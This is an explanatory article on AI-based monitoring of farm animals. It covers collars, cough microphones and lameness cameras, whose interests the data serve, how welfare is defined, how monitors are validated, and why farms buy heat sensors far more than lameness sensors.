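# Whose interests count when AI monitors farm animals

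## How farm monitoring works and who has a stake in it

Precision livestock farming means managing farm animals through continuous automatic measurement, with software that interprets the data and then either prompts a person to act or acts itself. The measurements come from collars, ear tags, cameras, microphones, weighing scales and capsules lodged in a cow's stomach. Farms have become fewer and much larger, and one person in charge of a very large herd cannot look at each animal for long, which is why the old way of watching animals no longer works, according to Berckmans (2026) in *Precision livestock farming*. Berckmans, one of the field's founders, defines the technology as a "management tool", using "tool" to mean that it supports farmers and vets without replacing them. Buller, Blokhuis and colleagues (2020), in *Animal Welfare Management in a Digital World*, quote an earlier definition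 by Wathes, in which the field applies "the principles of process engineering to livestock farming". Sensors measure what goes in and what comes out, and a controller adjusts the inputs to reach a target. Under this definition the animal is the process being controlled, and someone other than the animal chooses the target.

### One cow, one morning

The veterinary college at North Carolina State University runs a small teaching dairy, with 56 cows in the autumn of 2025. The cows wear electronic collars, and the dairy manager, Mike Veach, reads a report from the collars each morning. NC State's *Cow Collar Clues* describes one report in which Cow 708 has been lying down more than usual, Cow 701 has come into heat and is ready for breeding, and Cow 695 is no longer eating enough.

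A sensor in Cow 695's collar tracks how long she chews, which matters because a cow brings food back up from the rumen, the largest of her four stomach chambers, and chews it again. Data from the milking parlour show that she is giving less than her usual 70 pounds (32 kg) of milk a day. Such systems commonly store these readings on a server, often a remote one. Software then compares the cow with what is normal for her, for the herd and for the season. Her own baseline is important. Berckmans describes tests on 90 dairy cows in which a separate threshold for each cow identified lame cows better than a single threshold for all of them.

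The system then issues an alert, which here is a line in the morning report. Some systems act on the alert without a person. Tuyttens, Molento and Benaissa (2022), in *Twelve Threats of Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) for Animal Welfare*, cite software that changes the ventilation rate in a barn or lets a cow into a milking robot. But at NC State, Allison West, the vet, says she and her colleagues examine any cow the system flags for discomfort or a metabolic problem. If the rumen has slowed down, they can give fluids and probiotics before the problem gets worse.

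West estimates that the data helped her prevent a major illness at least five or six times in a year. This is a clinician's own count, with no uncollared cows for comparison, so nobody can tell how many of those animals would have recovered on their own. It also comes from a farm with a vet on site. West says nobody on a 1,000-cow dairy can track which cows are eating. That is a good argument for collars, but a farm that size also has fewer people per cow to respond to alerts.

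*Application of precision livestock farming* (Sani, van der Voort and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 151 sensor systems for dairy cows and sorted them into four levels: sensing, interpreting the data, integrating that interpretation with other information, and making a decision. The NC State system roughly reaches integration, since it puts chewing data alongside milk data, and Veach and West make the decision.

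### Who wants something from the data

Cow 695's missed meals matter to a surprising number of people, and they do not all want the same thing.

- The cow has the most direct stake. A failing rumen can lead to serious disease, and she is the one who will feel it. She also bears the weight of the collar and whatever treatment follows from a mistaken alert.
- The farmer needs the herd to pay. On a Welsh dairy farm, heat-detection collars saved 150 hours of labour in one breeding season, according to James (2026), in *How cow collars saved 150 hours of labour in breeding season*. The farm stood to recoup the cost within 2.3 years, through savings on labour and on "sweeper" bulls, which serve the cows that artificial insemination has missed. Money and care are hard to pull apart here. A farm manager told New Hampshire Public Radio (2025) that he would like to "save a cow because of this system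 picking up something", and went straight on to how much it costs to raise one.
- The farm worker may lose the dullest part of the job, or the job. NC State cites reporting by the New York Times that dairies have added thousands of cows without adding employees. Buller and colleagues point to research on the new data skills that the work demands, and on new forms of exploitation and marginalisation among farm workers.
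- The vet gets to treat cases earlier, and has a professional stake in who interprets the numbers. NC State teaches its students to advise farmers on what collar data mean.
- The technology company wants sales, and soon. A market research firm valued the livestock-monitoring industry at more than $5 billion in 2024, as Tan (2025), in *Forget cowbells. Cows wear high-tech collars now*, reported. Tuyttens and colleagues observe that thorough testing costs money and delays the launch, and that the results may be unwelcome.
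- The supermarket has a reputation to look after. Marks & Spencer, a British chain, is putting cameras on all 46 farms that supply its milk, according to DairyReporter's *M&S backs AI-powered herd monitoring as part of dairy welfare drive* (2026). Software turns lying time, feeding time, movement and social behaviour into a "cow comfort score". The company says that farmers in its trial changed bedding and stalls after seeing the lying times, which would be a real gain for the cows, though it gave no figures.
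- The regulator wants farms to keep the law, which in Britain and the EU usually means that somebody inspects the animals at least once a day. Animal health authorities could also use pooled data to spot an outbreak. Tuyttens and colleagues suspect that some farmers avoid welfare sensors because the records might invite inspection.
- The consumer wants affordable food and, to varying degrees, a decent life for the animal. In *What Difference Does a Visit Make?*, a 2016 study of citizens who toured a dairy farm, participants spoke most often about matters like good feed and clean water. They also wanted space, daylight and access to the outdoors for the cows.

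These differences affect which data people ask for. Tamminen, Högberg and colleagues (2025), in *Who cares for happy cows?*, held focus groups with ten Swedish dairy farmers and ten advisers, vets and industry staff about an imaginary welfare-monitoring tool. Farmers favoured signs that change daily and that they can act on at once, such as how full a cow's rumen looks. The others preferred measures that change more slowly, such as body condition, because these can show trends and be compared between farms. Farmers also hesitated to share data because they doubted that supervisory bodies would support them.

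Mergenthaler and Schröter (2026), in *Contextual Anthropocentrism and Animal Welfare Attitudes Among German Livestock Farmers*, asked 619 farmers who has a responsibility to farm animals. The farmers named themselves first, then consumers, retailers, processors and government. They put animal welfare organisations last, even though these organisations exist to speak for animals. The sample does not represent all German livestock farmers. Giersberg (2026), in *Seen but overlooked*, finds a similar gap in discussions of the ethics of AI in farming, where people in the sector talk about fairness, trust and privacy for humans, not animals.

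### Interests and preferences

An interest is something that makes a being's life or situation go better or worse, whether or not the being can say so. Cow 695 has an interest in a working rumen even though she does not know she has a rumen. Giersberg considers avoiding pain and experiencing pleasure the clearest examples of interests. People disagree about how much an animal's interests weigh against a human's, but Giersberg thinks nearly everyone gives animals' interests some weight, and cites the animal welfare laws of many countries as evidence.

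A preference is what an animal wants, or would choose if it could. What an animal wants is often good for it, but Fraser's *Understanding animal welfare* gives two examples where the two differ. A Labrador that gets all the food it likes may never be hungry but is likely to develop heart trouble. A smoker who quits feels miserable but is better off. Similarly, a cow may shy away from the vet's needle even though the injection is good for her, and nobody can explain the benefit to her.

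The people around an animal cannot simply infer its interests from its behaviour, so they end up judging on its behalf. Preferences are still good evidence, and researchers can learn some of them by letting animals choose between options. The law has made little use of that evidence. *Towards An Agency Turn in Animal Law* (2025) describes how lawmakers, because they give animals' own preferences no legal standing, rely on what humans believe to be in the animals' best interests, and tend to define those relative to human interests. On a farm, the person making that judgement usually also owns the animal. Giersberg proposes appointing representatives, including welfare scientists, behavioural biologists, vets and ethicists, to argue the animal's case while a technology is still in development. Giersberg concedes that they will be working with some uncertainty, though this understates how much.

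### Three ideas of a good life for a pig

Animal welfare is how well an animal's life goes for it, and Fraser distinguishes three accounts of it. On the biological functioning account, an animal fares well when it is healthy and uninjured and grows and breeds as it should. Farmers and vets have tended to think this way. On the affective state account, welfare depends on the animal's feelings, so pain, fear and hunger lower it and pleasure raises it. On the natural living account, welfare depends on whether the animal can live as its kind does. The three accounts often agree because a sick animal usually feels bad and behaves oddly too.

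Suppose, however, that a pig lives with five others in a pen with a bare, partly slatted floor and no straw. An overhead camera estimates its weight, which is on target. A microphone picks up no coughing, and the feeder data show that it is eating well. On the functioning account, this pig is doing well, and the readings from every sensor in the building support that conclusion.

The natural living account condemns the pen, because pigs root and forage and this one has nothing to root in. Luo, Reimert and colleagues (2020), in *Effects of Early and Current Environmental Enrichment on Behavior and Growth*, followed 192 pigs after weaning, in pens of six that were either barren or supplied with straw, sawdust and peat. The pigs with bedding explored, chewed and played more, and they nibbled and bit their penmates less. (Their pens were also twice as large, so some of the difference may come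 from space.)

On the affective account, barren housing is probably bad for pigs, though this is less certain. *Effects of early life and current housing on sensitivity to reward loss* summarises earlier research in which pigs in barren housing showed physiological signs of chronic stress. One of the earlier experiments also found these pigs more pessimistic, meaning they responded to an ambiguous signal as if nothing good would follow, but another found no such effect.

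People can agree on a pig's weight and the health of its lungs and still disagree about its welfare. Fraser describes two reviews of research on gestation stalls, in which a pregnant sow cannot walk about. In 1997 a scientific committee of the European Union found serious welfare problems in even the best stalls. Australian scientists later reviewed much the same studies and concluded that stalls could meet pigs' welfare requirements. The Australians had looked almost entirely at health, injuries, growth and reproduction, while the Europeans also considered fear, frustration and the chance to explore and root.

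The Australian reviewers accepted that feelings matter, but justified their choice by arguing that any significant threat to welfare would eventually affect health and functioning. If that is true, weighing pigs indirectly measures how they feel, and the three accounts are equivalent for practical purposes. Berckmans similarly argues that welfare and efficiency rise together, because frustration and stress burn feed that would otherwise become meat. But the effect can be too small to detect. Although Luo and colleagues found that pigs with bedding ate more and grew heavier, they also cite two studies in which enrichment made no difference to growth. If a pig can spend its life in a barren pen without reliably weighing less, its weight is a poor measure of how the pen affects its welfare.

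Researchers' views have changed since Fraser wrote. *Translating Ethical Principles into Law, Regulations and Workable Animal Welfare Practices* (2025) describes a more unified understanding that treats feelings and bodily function as one system and keeps natural living as a benchmark for judging restrictions. *From concept to action* (2025), a paper on zoos, reports support for putting affective states at the centre, on the reasoning that an animal whose psychological needs are met will probably also be healthy and behave naturally. Farm sensors still mostly measure bodily function. Buller and colleagues warn that health and productivity may come to define welfare simply because those are the data available. Some farmers would be comfortable with that. In the German survey, respondents with more human-centred views were more likely to choose performance and feed intake as signs of well-being,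 and less likely to choose species-typical behaviour or a positive state of mind.

Tuyttens and colleagues point out that the software may also treat the average as good and signal only departures from it. Cow 695 triggered an alert because she had changed, but a pig that has lived in a bare pen since birth, among others in bare pens, might never trigger one.

### How anyone checks a monitor

Collars measure a cow's health and feelings only through proxies, or indirect signs. For example, the minutes she spends chewing are a proxy for the state of her rumen, which is a looser proxy for how she feels.

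To find out whether a proxy works, researchers compare the system's output with a reference standard, which is a judgement or finding they treat as correct, such as a vet's examination. Developers also use such judgements, called labels, to train the software. Tuyttens and colleagues explain that if the people who supplied the labels misjudged the animals, the software will reproduce their errors and make them look objective. *Integrating Physiological Biomarkers into Precision Livestock Farming for Laying Hens* (2026) adds that a system can classify its data very accurately and still fall short of a biologically valid assessment of welfare.

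External validation means testing a system on animals and farms that played no part in building it. Tuyttens and colleagues recount a student project in which software seemed to tell wolves from huskies very well, but had actually learned to detect the snow in nearly all the wolf photographs. Farm monitoring software can similarly learn to recognize features of a barn instead of the animals in it. *Climate-smart precision poultry farming* (2026) warns that developers train most models on data from large commercial farms, and that these models may give wrong advice on small or unusual ones. According to figures Tuyttens and colleagues collected in 2022, external validation trials existed for 14% of the systems on sale for assessing dairy cow welfare, and only 23% of publications on pig monitoring included proper validation.

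Three numbers describe how well a system does in such a test. In an invented example, 50 cows in a herd of 1,000 are ill.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Healthy | 95 | 855 | 950 |

Sensitivity is the share of truly affected animals that the system flags, here 40 out of 50, or 80%. Specificity is the share of unaffected animals that it correctly leaves alone: 855 out of 950, or 90%. Both sound respectable. But the farmer who gets 135 alerts will find a sick cow behind only 40 of them. That share, about 30%, is the positive predictive value, and it depends on how common the illness is:

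PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

The same system's positive predictive value rises to 67% in a herd where 200 of the 1,000 cows are ill, so a seller can make the product look better by quoting the figure from a very sick herd. The farmer can also change the alarm threshold, the score above which the system sends an alert. A lower threshold catches more sick cows but produces more false alarms.

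All of these numbers depend on the reference standard being right. This is where a farm animal's position differs most from a person's, because the animal cannot say that a reading is wrong. Tuyttens and colleagues mention that only about 5% of wearable devices for humans appear to have had formal scientific validation, a worse record than that of the cow sensors. But someone whose watch reports a terrible night can say that she slept well, and a patient can tell the nurse that it hurts while the screen shows nothing wrong.

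Tony Louters, a Californian farmer with 700 collared cows, told Tan that the collar is "the closest we can get to talking to the cows". At 5:30 one morning, he got a computer alert that a cow would fall ill within 48 hours. By 6:00 he had given her probiotics and warm water, and she did not fall ill. She would have stayed well if the alert was right and the remedy worked, but also if she had been fine all along.

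People do check alerts. A farmer in the Swedish focus groups described getting an "attention list" each morning and then going to look at the cows on it. Such visits can reveal false alarms but not missed cases, because a missed cow isn't on the list. NC State describes the labour saving as coming from not having to check the cows that the data show are fine.

A second measurement can sometimes help settle a disagreement between a monitor and a farmer. Berckmans reports a trial in which a cough monitor ran in a pig house while the farmer had no access to its alerts. The farmer began treating the first outbreak of respiratory disease only after ten days and never noticed the third. The pigs ate less during every outbreak, which supports the monitor's readings over the farmer's judgment, at least on that farm.

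When a measure of an animal's feelings is checked against a second measure, the second is also a proxy. Valfré, Buchini and colleagues (2026), in *Resilience Metrics in Pigs*, gave weaned piglets either plain plastic chains or a richer set of objects to handle, then took several measures, including stress hormone in the hair and whether a piglet went back to its food after a recording of barking dogs. The piglets with the richer set did better on the biomarkers and on signs of coping, but the measures of attention separated the groups less well. When the measures disagree, the piglets can't tell us which one is right. Feelings are even harder to detect in laying hens, because commercial systems mostly track the air in the house and the feed, water and eggs of the whole flock. One hen in pain barely changes those figures, so nobody gets an alert to check on her.

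## Heat sensors and lameness sensors: what farms buy

Sensors can measure a cow's movements more easily than her feelings. Most of the collars and leg bands that dairy farmers buy contain an accelerometer, a chip that registers changes in motion. Software turns its readings into steps, hours spent lying down or a general activity score. Farmers often use leg-mounted accelerometers to detect both lameness and heat, according to Texas Dairy Matters (2025), an advice service for farmers. Heat, or estrus, is the short period when a cow is fertile and will accept a bull. Lameness is abnormal walking, usually because a foot or leg hurts. The same chip can help a farmer breed cows and help a cow with a sore foot, but farms have mostly bought it for breeding.

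### One chip, two patterns

A cow in heat walks more and tries to mount other cows. *Advancing precision livestock farming* (Tedeschi, Guarnido-Lopez and colleagues, 2025) reports that her movement rises to two to four times its usual level. She also spends 10% to 30% less time chewing the cud before heat begins. The software looks for the rise in activity, and a collar that also records chewing can check for the drop in cud-chewing.

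Lame cows become less active, but the change is smaller than the rise in activity during heat. *Hooves, Sensors, and Signals* (Hudson, Nicodemus and colleagues, 2026), a review of 43 studies, describes a test that flagged any cow whose activity fell 5% below her own average for the previous ten days. Of 38 lame cows, 21 had slowed down seven to ten days before anyone could see that something was wrong. Lame cows also lie down more. In one herd of 59, they averaged 13.0 hours a day, compared with 10.9 for the others. In a study of 1,319 cows on 28 farms, those that lay down for more than 14.5 hours a day had about 16 times the odds of being severely lame, although the confidence interval ran from 6 to 45.

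A 5% drop in movement is much harder to interpret than a doubling, because feed, housing, the stage of lactation and other illnesses all change how much a cow moves. Hudson and colleagues found three studies of wearable sensors that reported accuracy for lameness, ranging from 76% to 87%. For heat, Sani and colleagues found that the best systems had close to perfect sensitivity and specificity.

Heat alerts are also easier to check than lameness alerts. Someone inseminates the cow, and some weeks later a scan shows whether she is pregnant. Insemination can fail even when the alert was right, so one failure proves little, but a farmer who acts on fifty alerts will learn whether to trust them. To check a lameness alert, someone has to watch the cow walk, and even trained observers agree only moderately about which cows are lame.

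### The uptake gap

Writers on this subject tend to quote figures from Italy. Tuyttens and colleagues cite a survey, published in 2019, in which 48.6% of farms had automated heat detection and 0.2% had automated monitoring of locomotion problems. They also cite a 2016 count of at least 11 accelerometer systems on the market for heat and two for lameness. These numbers are old now, and Lamanna, Muca and colleagues (2026) point out in *Smart Enough?* that the survey covered only the province of Cremona, one of Italy's most intensive dairy districts.

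Newer surveys mostly count devices and leave out what farmers use them for, so they cannot update the comparison directly. Lamanna and colleagues surveyed 53 Italian farms between May and November 2025 and found that 52.8% used collars and 18.9% used pedometers. They recruited respondents through Instagram and a trade magazine, and most respondents were 35 or younger, so the sample probably leans towards people who like technology.

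Farmers Weekly's *Wearable tech for cows* found that 61% of about 60 British users of wearables had collars and 23% had ear tags. They valued these for heat detection along with chewing, activity and health alerts. In a 2025 American industry survey, 83% of operators used at least one technology to track the health of individual animals, according to Dairy Herd Management's *A Future of Tech Synergy*. Bovine Veterinarian's *Data Fatigue* reports that the use of health monitoring had fallen by six percentage points a year later. Official American figures don't show how many farms use activity or lameness sensors. The ten dairy technologies that the USDA Economic Research Service examined in depth, with data to 2021, include artificial insemination, embryo transfer and sexed semen but neither kind of sensor.

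Accelerometers are now common, at least among farms that answer surveys, and many farms without lameness detection already own hardware that could contribute to it. Lamanna and colleagues report that farmers can buy and use heat detection today, while automated lameness detection is largely at the research or pilot stage.

Farmers also chose up to three functions they wanted in their next device. Heat detection was chosen by 35.8% and lameness detection by 24.5%, a far smaller gap than the one between purchases in Cremona. Some farmers may have left out heat detection because their collars already do it, so the 35.8% probably understates how much they value it.

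### Why lameness detection sells badly

The most obvious reason farms buy heat sensors is money. A cow has to calve to keep producing milk, and a farmer who misses her heat waits about three weeks for the next one. Watching for heat also takes a lot of time, which is why collars saved the Welsh farm so much labour. The sensors also work. Tuyttens and colleagues cite research in which commercial heat sensors detected heat at least as well as people watching the cows.

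Lameness is expensive too. Hudson and colleagues estimate that each case costs $120 to $300, based on studies more than ten years old, and say that 20% to 30% of cows in commercial herds are commonly lame. On those figures, a herd of 100 with one case per lame cow loses between $2,400 and $9,000. But a sensor can save only the losses that earlier treatment would prevent, and the farmer still has to pay someone to treat the foot. Nobody has good long-term figures for this saving. This uncertainty matters to buyers. Tedeschi and colleagues describe a survey of 378 Brazilian dairy farms in which return on investment scored 4.48 out of 5 as a factor in adopting technology, just behind technical support. When asked why they had not invested, 36% of farmers said other parts of the farm needed the money and 24% said they were unsure of the return.

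Tuyttens and colleagues suggest three further reasons for the poor uptake of welfare technology, some of which apply to lameness better than others. One is that farmers tend to equate welfare with health and performance. This helps explain why hardly anyone sells a sensor for play or contentment, but it explains little about the poor uptake of lameness sensors, because lameness is a health problem by any definition.

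Farmers also generally believe that their animals' welfare is already adequate, which seems more important here. In large herds, people easily miss a slight change in how a cow walks, so a farmer who has noticed three lame cows may think there are only three. A lameness sensor that finds the others solves a problem the farmer doesn't know about, whereas farmers know when a cow has failed to get pregnant.

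The last reason, fear of scrutiny, is a plausible conjecture. A log of lameness alerts could embarrass a farm in a way that a log of missed heats would not, because it shows when the farm learned that a cow might be in pain and how long she then waited for treatment.

### What researchers are trying to build

The literature mostly suggests that engineers do not care more about fertility than about lameness. Tuyttens and colleagues say that research and development often focuses more on welfare than on production, but that few of the welfare systems reach the market. In the review by Sani and colleagues, 52 of the 151 dairy sensor systems concerned mastitis, a painful udder infection that also spoils milk, while 50 concerned fertility, 35 locomotion and 14 metabolic disorders.

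| | Heat or fertility | Lameness or locomotion |
|---|---|---|
| Systems in research articles, 2014–2024 (Sani and colleagues) | 50 | 35 |
| Accelerometer systems on sale, 2016 count (Tuyttens and colleagues) | at least 11 | 2 |
| Farms with automated detection, Cremona, published 2019 (Tuyttens and colleagues) | 48.6% | 0.2% |
| Farms wanting it in their next device, Italy, 2025 (Lamanna and colleagues) | 35.8% | 24.5% |

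The rows come from different years and measure different things, but the gap is modest in research and in farmers' wishes, and very wide in what companies sold and farms installed. Much of the research also stops before producing anything a farmer could use. Sani and colleagues found no system at their top level, where the software recommends or carries out an action. They complain that researchers are still devising new algorithms for mastitis and heat, much as they were a decade earlier.

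*Precision Livestock Farming Applied to Swine Farms* (Trabachini, Moreira and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 75 articles on pigs. Thirty produced welfare indicators, 11% fell under productive and economic management, and only four examined whether the systems were reliable. Neither review establishes how much of the research serves animals, because Trabachini and colleagues used "animal welfare" as a search term and Sani and colleagues left out devices designed mainly to raise production.

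An article's stated aim is also weak evidence of what its technology will do on a farm. Williamson and Hartley (2024), in *Responsible development of digital livestock technologies for agricultural challenges*, observe that researchers have paid little direct attention to the purposes of these technologies. People who write about adoption often take the technology's value for granted and treat farmers' reluctance as the obstacle. Elliott and Werkheiser, whom Williamson and Hartley cite, warn that goals such as welfare, profit and sustainability can conflict, and argue that developers should therefore say which ones they are pursuing.

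### Does efficiency serve the animal?

If welfare and profit never conflicted, it would matter much less that farms buy sensors for profit. Berckmans offers the most developed case for thinking that they largely coincide. It runs roughly as follows:

1. A farm animal's energy comes from its feed. It spends this energy on basic bodily functions and immunity, on keeping its temperature steady, on moving, on its mental state, and on what the farmer sells (growth, milk, eggs or offspring).
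2. The product gets only what the other uses leave over.
3. Poor conditions make the other uses more expensive. An infected pig spends more on its immune system, a cold one on keeping warm, and a frustrated one on stress.
4. So an animal in poor conditions yields less from the same feed.
5. Sensors can measure each of these uses, which lets the farmer find the losses and gives a financial reason to remove them.

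Measuring efficiency would then benefit the animal as well as the farmer. Berckmans adds that more efficient farms could meet rising demand without keeping many more animals.

The first two steps are basic physiology. The third is well supported for disease and temperature, but much less so for mental states. Berckmans's main evidence on mental states is an experiment that divided a pig's heart rate into basal, physical and mental components. When the researchers exposed pigs to a sudden stressful sound, the algorithm responded at the right moment, but the mental component did not differ significantly before, during and after the sound. It did correlate with noradrenaline, a stress hormone, at r = 0.68. This suggests that stress can be detected, but a farmer can't work out from it how much feed the stress used up. The fifth step also falls short on mental states. No heart-rate sensor suitable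 for continuous use on livestock is on the market, so farmers can't yet measure the mental component, which is the part of the energy budget closest to the animal's feelings.

Even if all suffering wastes feed, it doesn't follow that saving feed always reduces suffering. Play and walking use energy. Berckmans says that both are essential to a pig's health and wants to reduce fighting instead. But play and fighting draw on the same part of the pig's energy budget, so a farmer who looked only at total energy use would prefer a pig that lay still.

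The argument works best for treatable disease that spreads through a group. In the trial Berckmans reports, where the farmer couldn't see the cough monitor's alerts, quicker treatment would have helped both the pigs and the farmer's income. The same goes for a sick dairy cow, since she is valuable enough for the farmer to treat individually.

It works less well when the farmer can replace the animal. Suppose a collar shows that an old cow with a low milk yield is going lame. The farmer can pay for treatment and accept weeks of reduced milk, or send her to slaughter and bring in a young cow. Slaughter may well raise the herd's average yield per kilogram of feed, although the lame cow was never treated. Early detection could make slaughter easier, because a cow that still walks fairly well is fit to travel. Hudson and colleagues count premature culling among the costs of lameness, so farmers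 often have a financial reason to treat. But that reason weakens as the cow gets older, even though she is in no less pain.

Fast growth is a harder case because the efficient animal is the one with the problem. A chicken that reaches slaughter weight sooner spends fewer days using feed to stay alive, but heavy birds are prone to lameness and can have trouble getting to their feed. Berckmans describes trials in which a computer adjusted the ration to slow the birds' early growth, so that their skeletons could develop before they put on muscle. Mortality was 1.2%, against 3.1% among birds that ate as much as they liked. The lower mortality is a real benefit of monitoring, but about 97% of the unrestricted birds also survived the trial, and a farmer might find their higher death rate acceptable. The slower-growing birds may also have been hungry, which neither their weight nor their survival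 would reveal.

A farm's financial reason to help an animal depends on the animal's price. Sani and colleagues attribute the development of precision dairy farming as a separate field partly to the high value of each cow. A broiler chicken is worth a few dollars, less than a vet would charge to look at it, and the feed that one sick bird wastes is worth even less. The bird may suffer as much as the cow, but the farm has no financial reason to call a vet for it.

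### The pig-cough monitor

The monitor in that blinded trial came from SoundTalks, a Belgian company founded in 2011. Each microphone covers a ten-metre radius in a pig house and sends the sound to an online service, where software picks out coughs and issues yellow warnings and red alarms. Boehringer Ingelheim, a drug company that sells animal vaccines, began working with SoundTalks in February 2019 and announced that April that it had bought a minority stake (Boehringer Ingelheim, 2019).

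Monitoring coughs suits a drug company. A cough alert leads to a vet, a diagnosis and often a medicine or a vaccination plan. An alert that pigs were bored would lead farmers to add straw, which Boehringer doesn't sell. Coughing is still worth measuring, since lung disease is miserable for pigs, but the commercial benefit helps explain why a company would pay to market this monitor, rather than a different one, to farmers.

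Dries Berckmans, the chief executive of SoundTalks (Daniel Berckmans wrote the paper on feed energy), told Pig Progress, in *Boehringer Ingelheim and SoundTalks go their separate ways*, that the original idea was a health platform with many kinds of monitoring, including other companies' cameras. But Covid-19 disrupted the launch, and the cough monitor ended up as the only technology in Boehringer's portfolio, which was mostly vaccines. Boehringer stopped distributing it in October 2025, citing its focus on vaccines and lower uptake than expected. Dries Berckmans told AgNavigator, in *PLF pioneer SoundTalks plots growth after Boehringer distribution partnership winds down* (2025), that a return on investment is "difficult to prove" year after year. He also said that existing investors were staying, but the article doesn't mention whether Boehringer is still one of them.

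Boehringer's staff made the most detailed economic case for the monitor. Polson and Alonso (2024), in *Development of a methodology for the standardized economic assessment of SoundTalks*, put 1,655 pigs in two rooms and infected three pigs in each pen with a bacterium and then a virus, both of which cause respiratory disease. One group was treated on the day of the first alert, another five days later and the last ten days later. Pigs treated on the day of the alert grew 12.7 grams a day faster than those treated five days later, and 20.4 grams a day faster than those treated ten days later. They also needed fewer individual treatments.

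Polson and Alonso calculated an average benefit of about $6.50 for every dollar spent on the monitor, based on the comparison with the five-day group. Mortality was 0.26 percentage points higher in the group treated at once than in the five-day group, though that difference may be due to chance, and 1.22 points lower than in the ten-day group. The calculation covers growth, feed, deaths and treatment costs, so the pigs' discomfort affects the result only through those.

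The experiment also can't show how much the monitor contributed, because every group's treatment date depended on the alert and no group had a stockperson decide when the pigs were ill. If a good stockperson would have noticed the outbreak on the same day, the monitor would have added nothing. A trial with a large Spanish producer made a similar comparison, though with only one caregiver on that company's farms. According to Pig Progress, this skilled caregiver took an average of 2.6 days to respond to outbreaks in a barn without alarms and 0.2 days in a barn with them.

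Other tests have gone less well. *PLFPigCarc Research Update* (2020) describes a trial by Teagasc, Ireland's public farm research agency, of a cough monitor called SOMO, which works on the same principle. The researchers followed 1,573 pigs to slaughter and then examined their lungs. The monitor's readings agreed with people's counts of coughs, but its alarm went off only once, although many of the pigs had lung lesions. The microphone worked, but the alarm threshold was wrong for that farm. *Artificial Intelligence for Automatic Monitoring of Respiratory Health Conditions* describes two experiments with SoundTalks. In one, the first alert came 27 days after infection reached pigs that the researchers had not deliberately infected. In the other, no alarm sounded even though pigs died. The reviewers blame the small groups, since the device is meant for large populations.

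Some evidence is favourable. In *Monitoring of Respiratory Disease Patterns in a Multimicrobially Infected Pig Population*, the SoundTalks score tracked the amount of swine influenza virus in a nursery. Researchers have also begun to use the score to judge other products. *AI-Based Respiratory Monitoring-Guided Evaluation of Rottlerin Therapy for PRRS* tests a treatment for a pig virus partly by whether the score improves. So a measure that a company developed to sell monitors is becoming a reference standard for respiratory health, while the evidence on its alarms is still mixed.

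A cough monitor benefits a sick pig if it leads to earlier treatment. Van Erp (2025), in *Monitoring respiratory symptoms in weaned piglets using a cough monitor*, leaves it to future research whether this happens and whether farmers would use less medication. The proposed study would record treatments in some units where staff can see the monitor's readings and in others where they can't.

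## Lameness cameras on dairy farms

Cameras avoid some of the obstacles that keep farms from buying lameness sensors. One camera covers a whole herd, no cow has to wear anything, and the cost is modest. Several published studies have tested CattleEye, a system from a Belfast company of the same name, and Marks & Spencer (M&S) is now extending it to every farm that supplies its milk. GEA, a German maker of milking equipment, has bought the company.

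Farmers Weekly's *How a low-cost camera improves lameness detection for dairy farm* gives the price as about £1 per cow per month, or 75p in larger herds, plus about £500 for the camera and equipment. A farm with 1,000 cows would pay £9,000 to £12,000 a year in monthly charges. FarmingUK's *Autonomous detection system reduces lameness four-fold, study says* puts the average cost of a case of lameness at £330. Hudson and colleagues took a much lower range of $120 to $300 from older studies, but thought it too low for today. At £330 a case, the farm would recover the yearly charge by preventing about 27 to 36 cases, not counting the cost of any extra foot trimming. Someone still has to treat the cows' feet. John Riley, who manages the office at Highfields Farm in Cheshire, told Farmers Weekly that CattleEye "isn't going to make lame cows better", only identify them sooner.

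### From a walking cow to a score

*Initial validation of an intelligent video surveillance system for automatic detection* (Anagnostopoulos, Griffiths and colleagues, 2023) describes how the system turns a few of a cow's steps into a number.

1. An ordinary security camera hangs over the passage that cows take out of the milking parlour and films each cow from above. At Highfields it is 4 metres up.
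2. The footage goes to the company's servers. The software needs at least 40 frames, which is two seconds of walking.
3. A tracking algorithm finds the outline of the cow's body and follows it from frame to frame. It works out which cow she is from her coat pattern and the shape of her head, which it has on record from when the herd joined the system.
4. The software marks reference points on her body and records where each one is in every frame. This produces a grid of numbers that describes how she moved.
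5. A convolutional neural network processes the grid. Such a network passes small filters over its input, and each filter responds to a particular pattern, here a pattern of movement. Training adjusts the filters until the network's outputs match examples that people have already judged.
6. The network averages the filters' responses and combines the averages into one number, from 0 for good mobility to 100 for very poor mobility.

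British farms usually grade mobility from 0 (sound) to 3 (severely lame), and grades 2 and 3 count as lame. CattleEye scores cows from 0 to 100 and gives each grade a quarter of that scale, so a score of 50 or more means lame. Cows scoring 49 and 51 walk almost identically, but only the second counts as lame. The finer scale lets a farmer see a cow drift from 26 to 49 while her grade stays at 1. Farmers can also set their own threshold for sending a cow to the foot trimmer, and Farmers Weekly reports that they may set it lower for young cows, which normally walk better.

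The system scores a cow each time she leaves the parlour, which can mean 14 to 21 scores a week. Researchers have mostly used the weekly average, so one bad reading caused by another cow pushing past her has little effect. A human scorer may see her for a few seconds once a week.

Nobody outside the company can check which movements raise a cow's score. *Video-Based Automated Lameness Detection for Dairy Cows*, by researchers working on a rival method, describes the network as undisclosed and criticises its reliance on overhead views. According to *Computer Vision for Cattle Health and Welfare Monitoring*, people who score cows look for an arched back, a bobbing head and short or uneven strides. Uneven strides should be visible from above, but an arched back and a bobbing head are easier to see from the side. The network may therefore depend on different signs from the ones a vet would look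 for.

### Why people miss lame cows

Dairy Global, a trade magazine, reports that farmers recognise only a third of the cows in their herds that researchers have graded as severely lame.

This is partly because few people have time to study the walk of several hundred cows a day. Dairy Global also suggests that cows may instinctively hide lameness until it becomes severe, to protect themselves. How much they hide is hard to establish, since a cow who hid her pain completely would look like a cow with none. If they do hide it, the farmer, the vet and the camera will all miss a slightly sore foot.

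Trained scorers do better than farmers, but they often disagree with one another. In a study by Anagnostopoulos and colleagues, two vets who had trained under the same expert and worked together for more than two years both scored 903 cows. The second vet graded as lame only 51% of the cows that the first vet did. Even the same assessor will often give the same video different scores on different days, according to the University of British Columbia Dairy Centre's *Reimagining Lameness Assessments on Farm with Elo-rankings, crowd workers, and AI* (2025).

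Developers use human scores to train a lameness camera's network, and UBC Dairy Centre warns that unreliable scores will produce a flawed system. Random scoring mistakes do less harm than shared ones because they tend to cancel out over enough examples. But if every scorer overlooks a slight shortening of the stride, the network will classify cows with that stride as sound, and more footage scored the same way will not correct the error.

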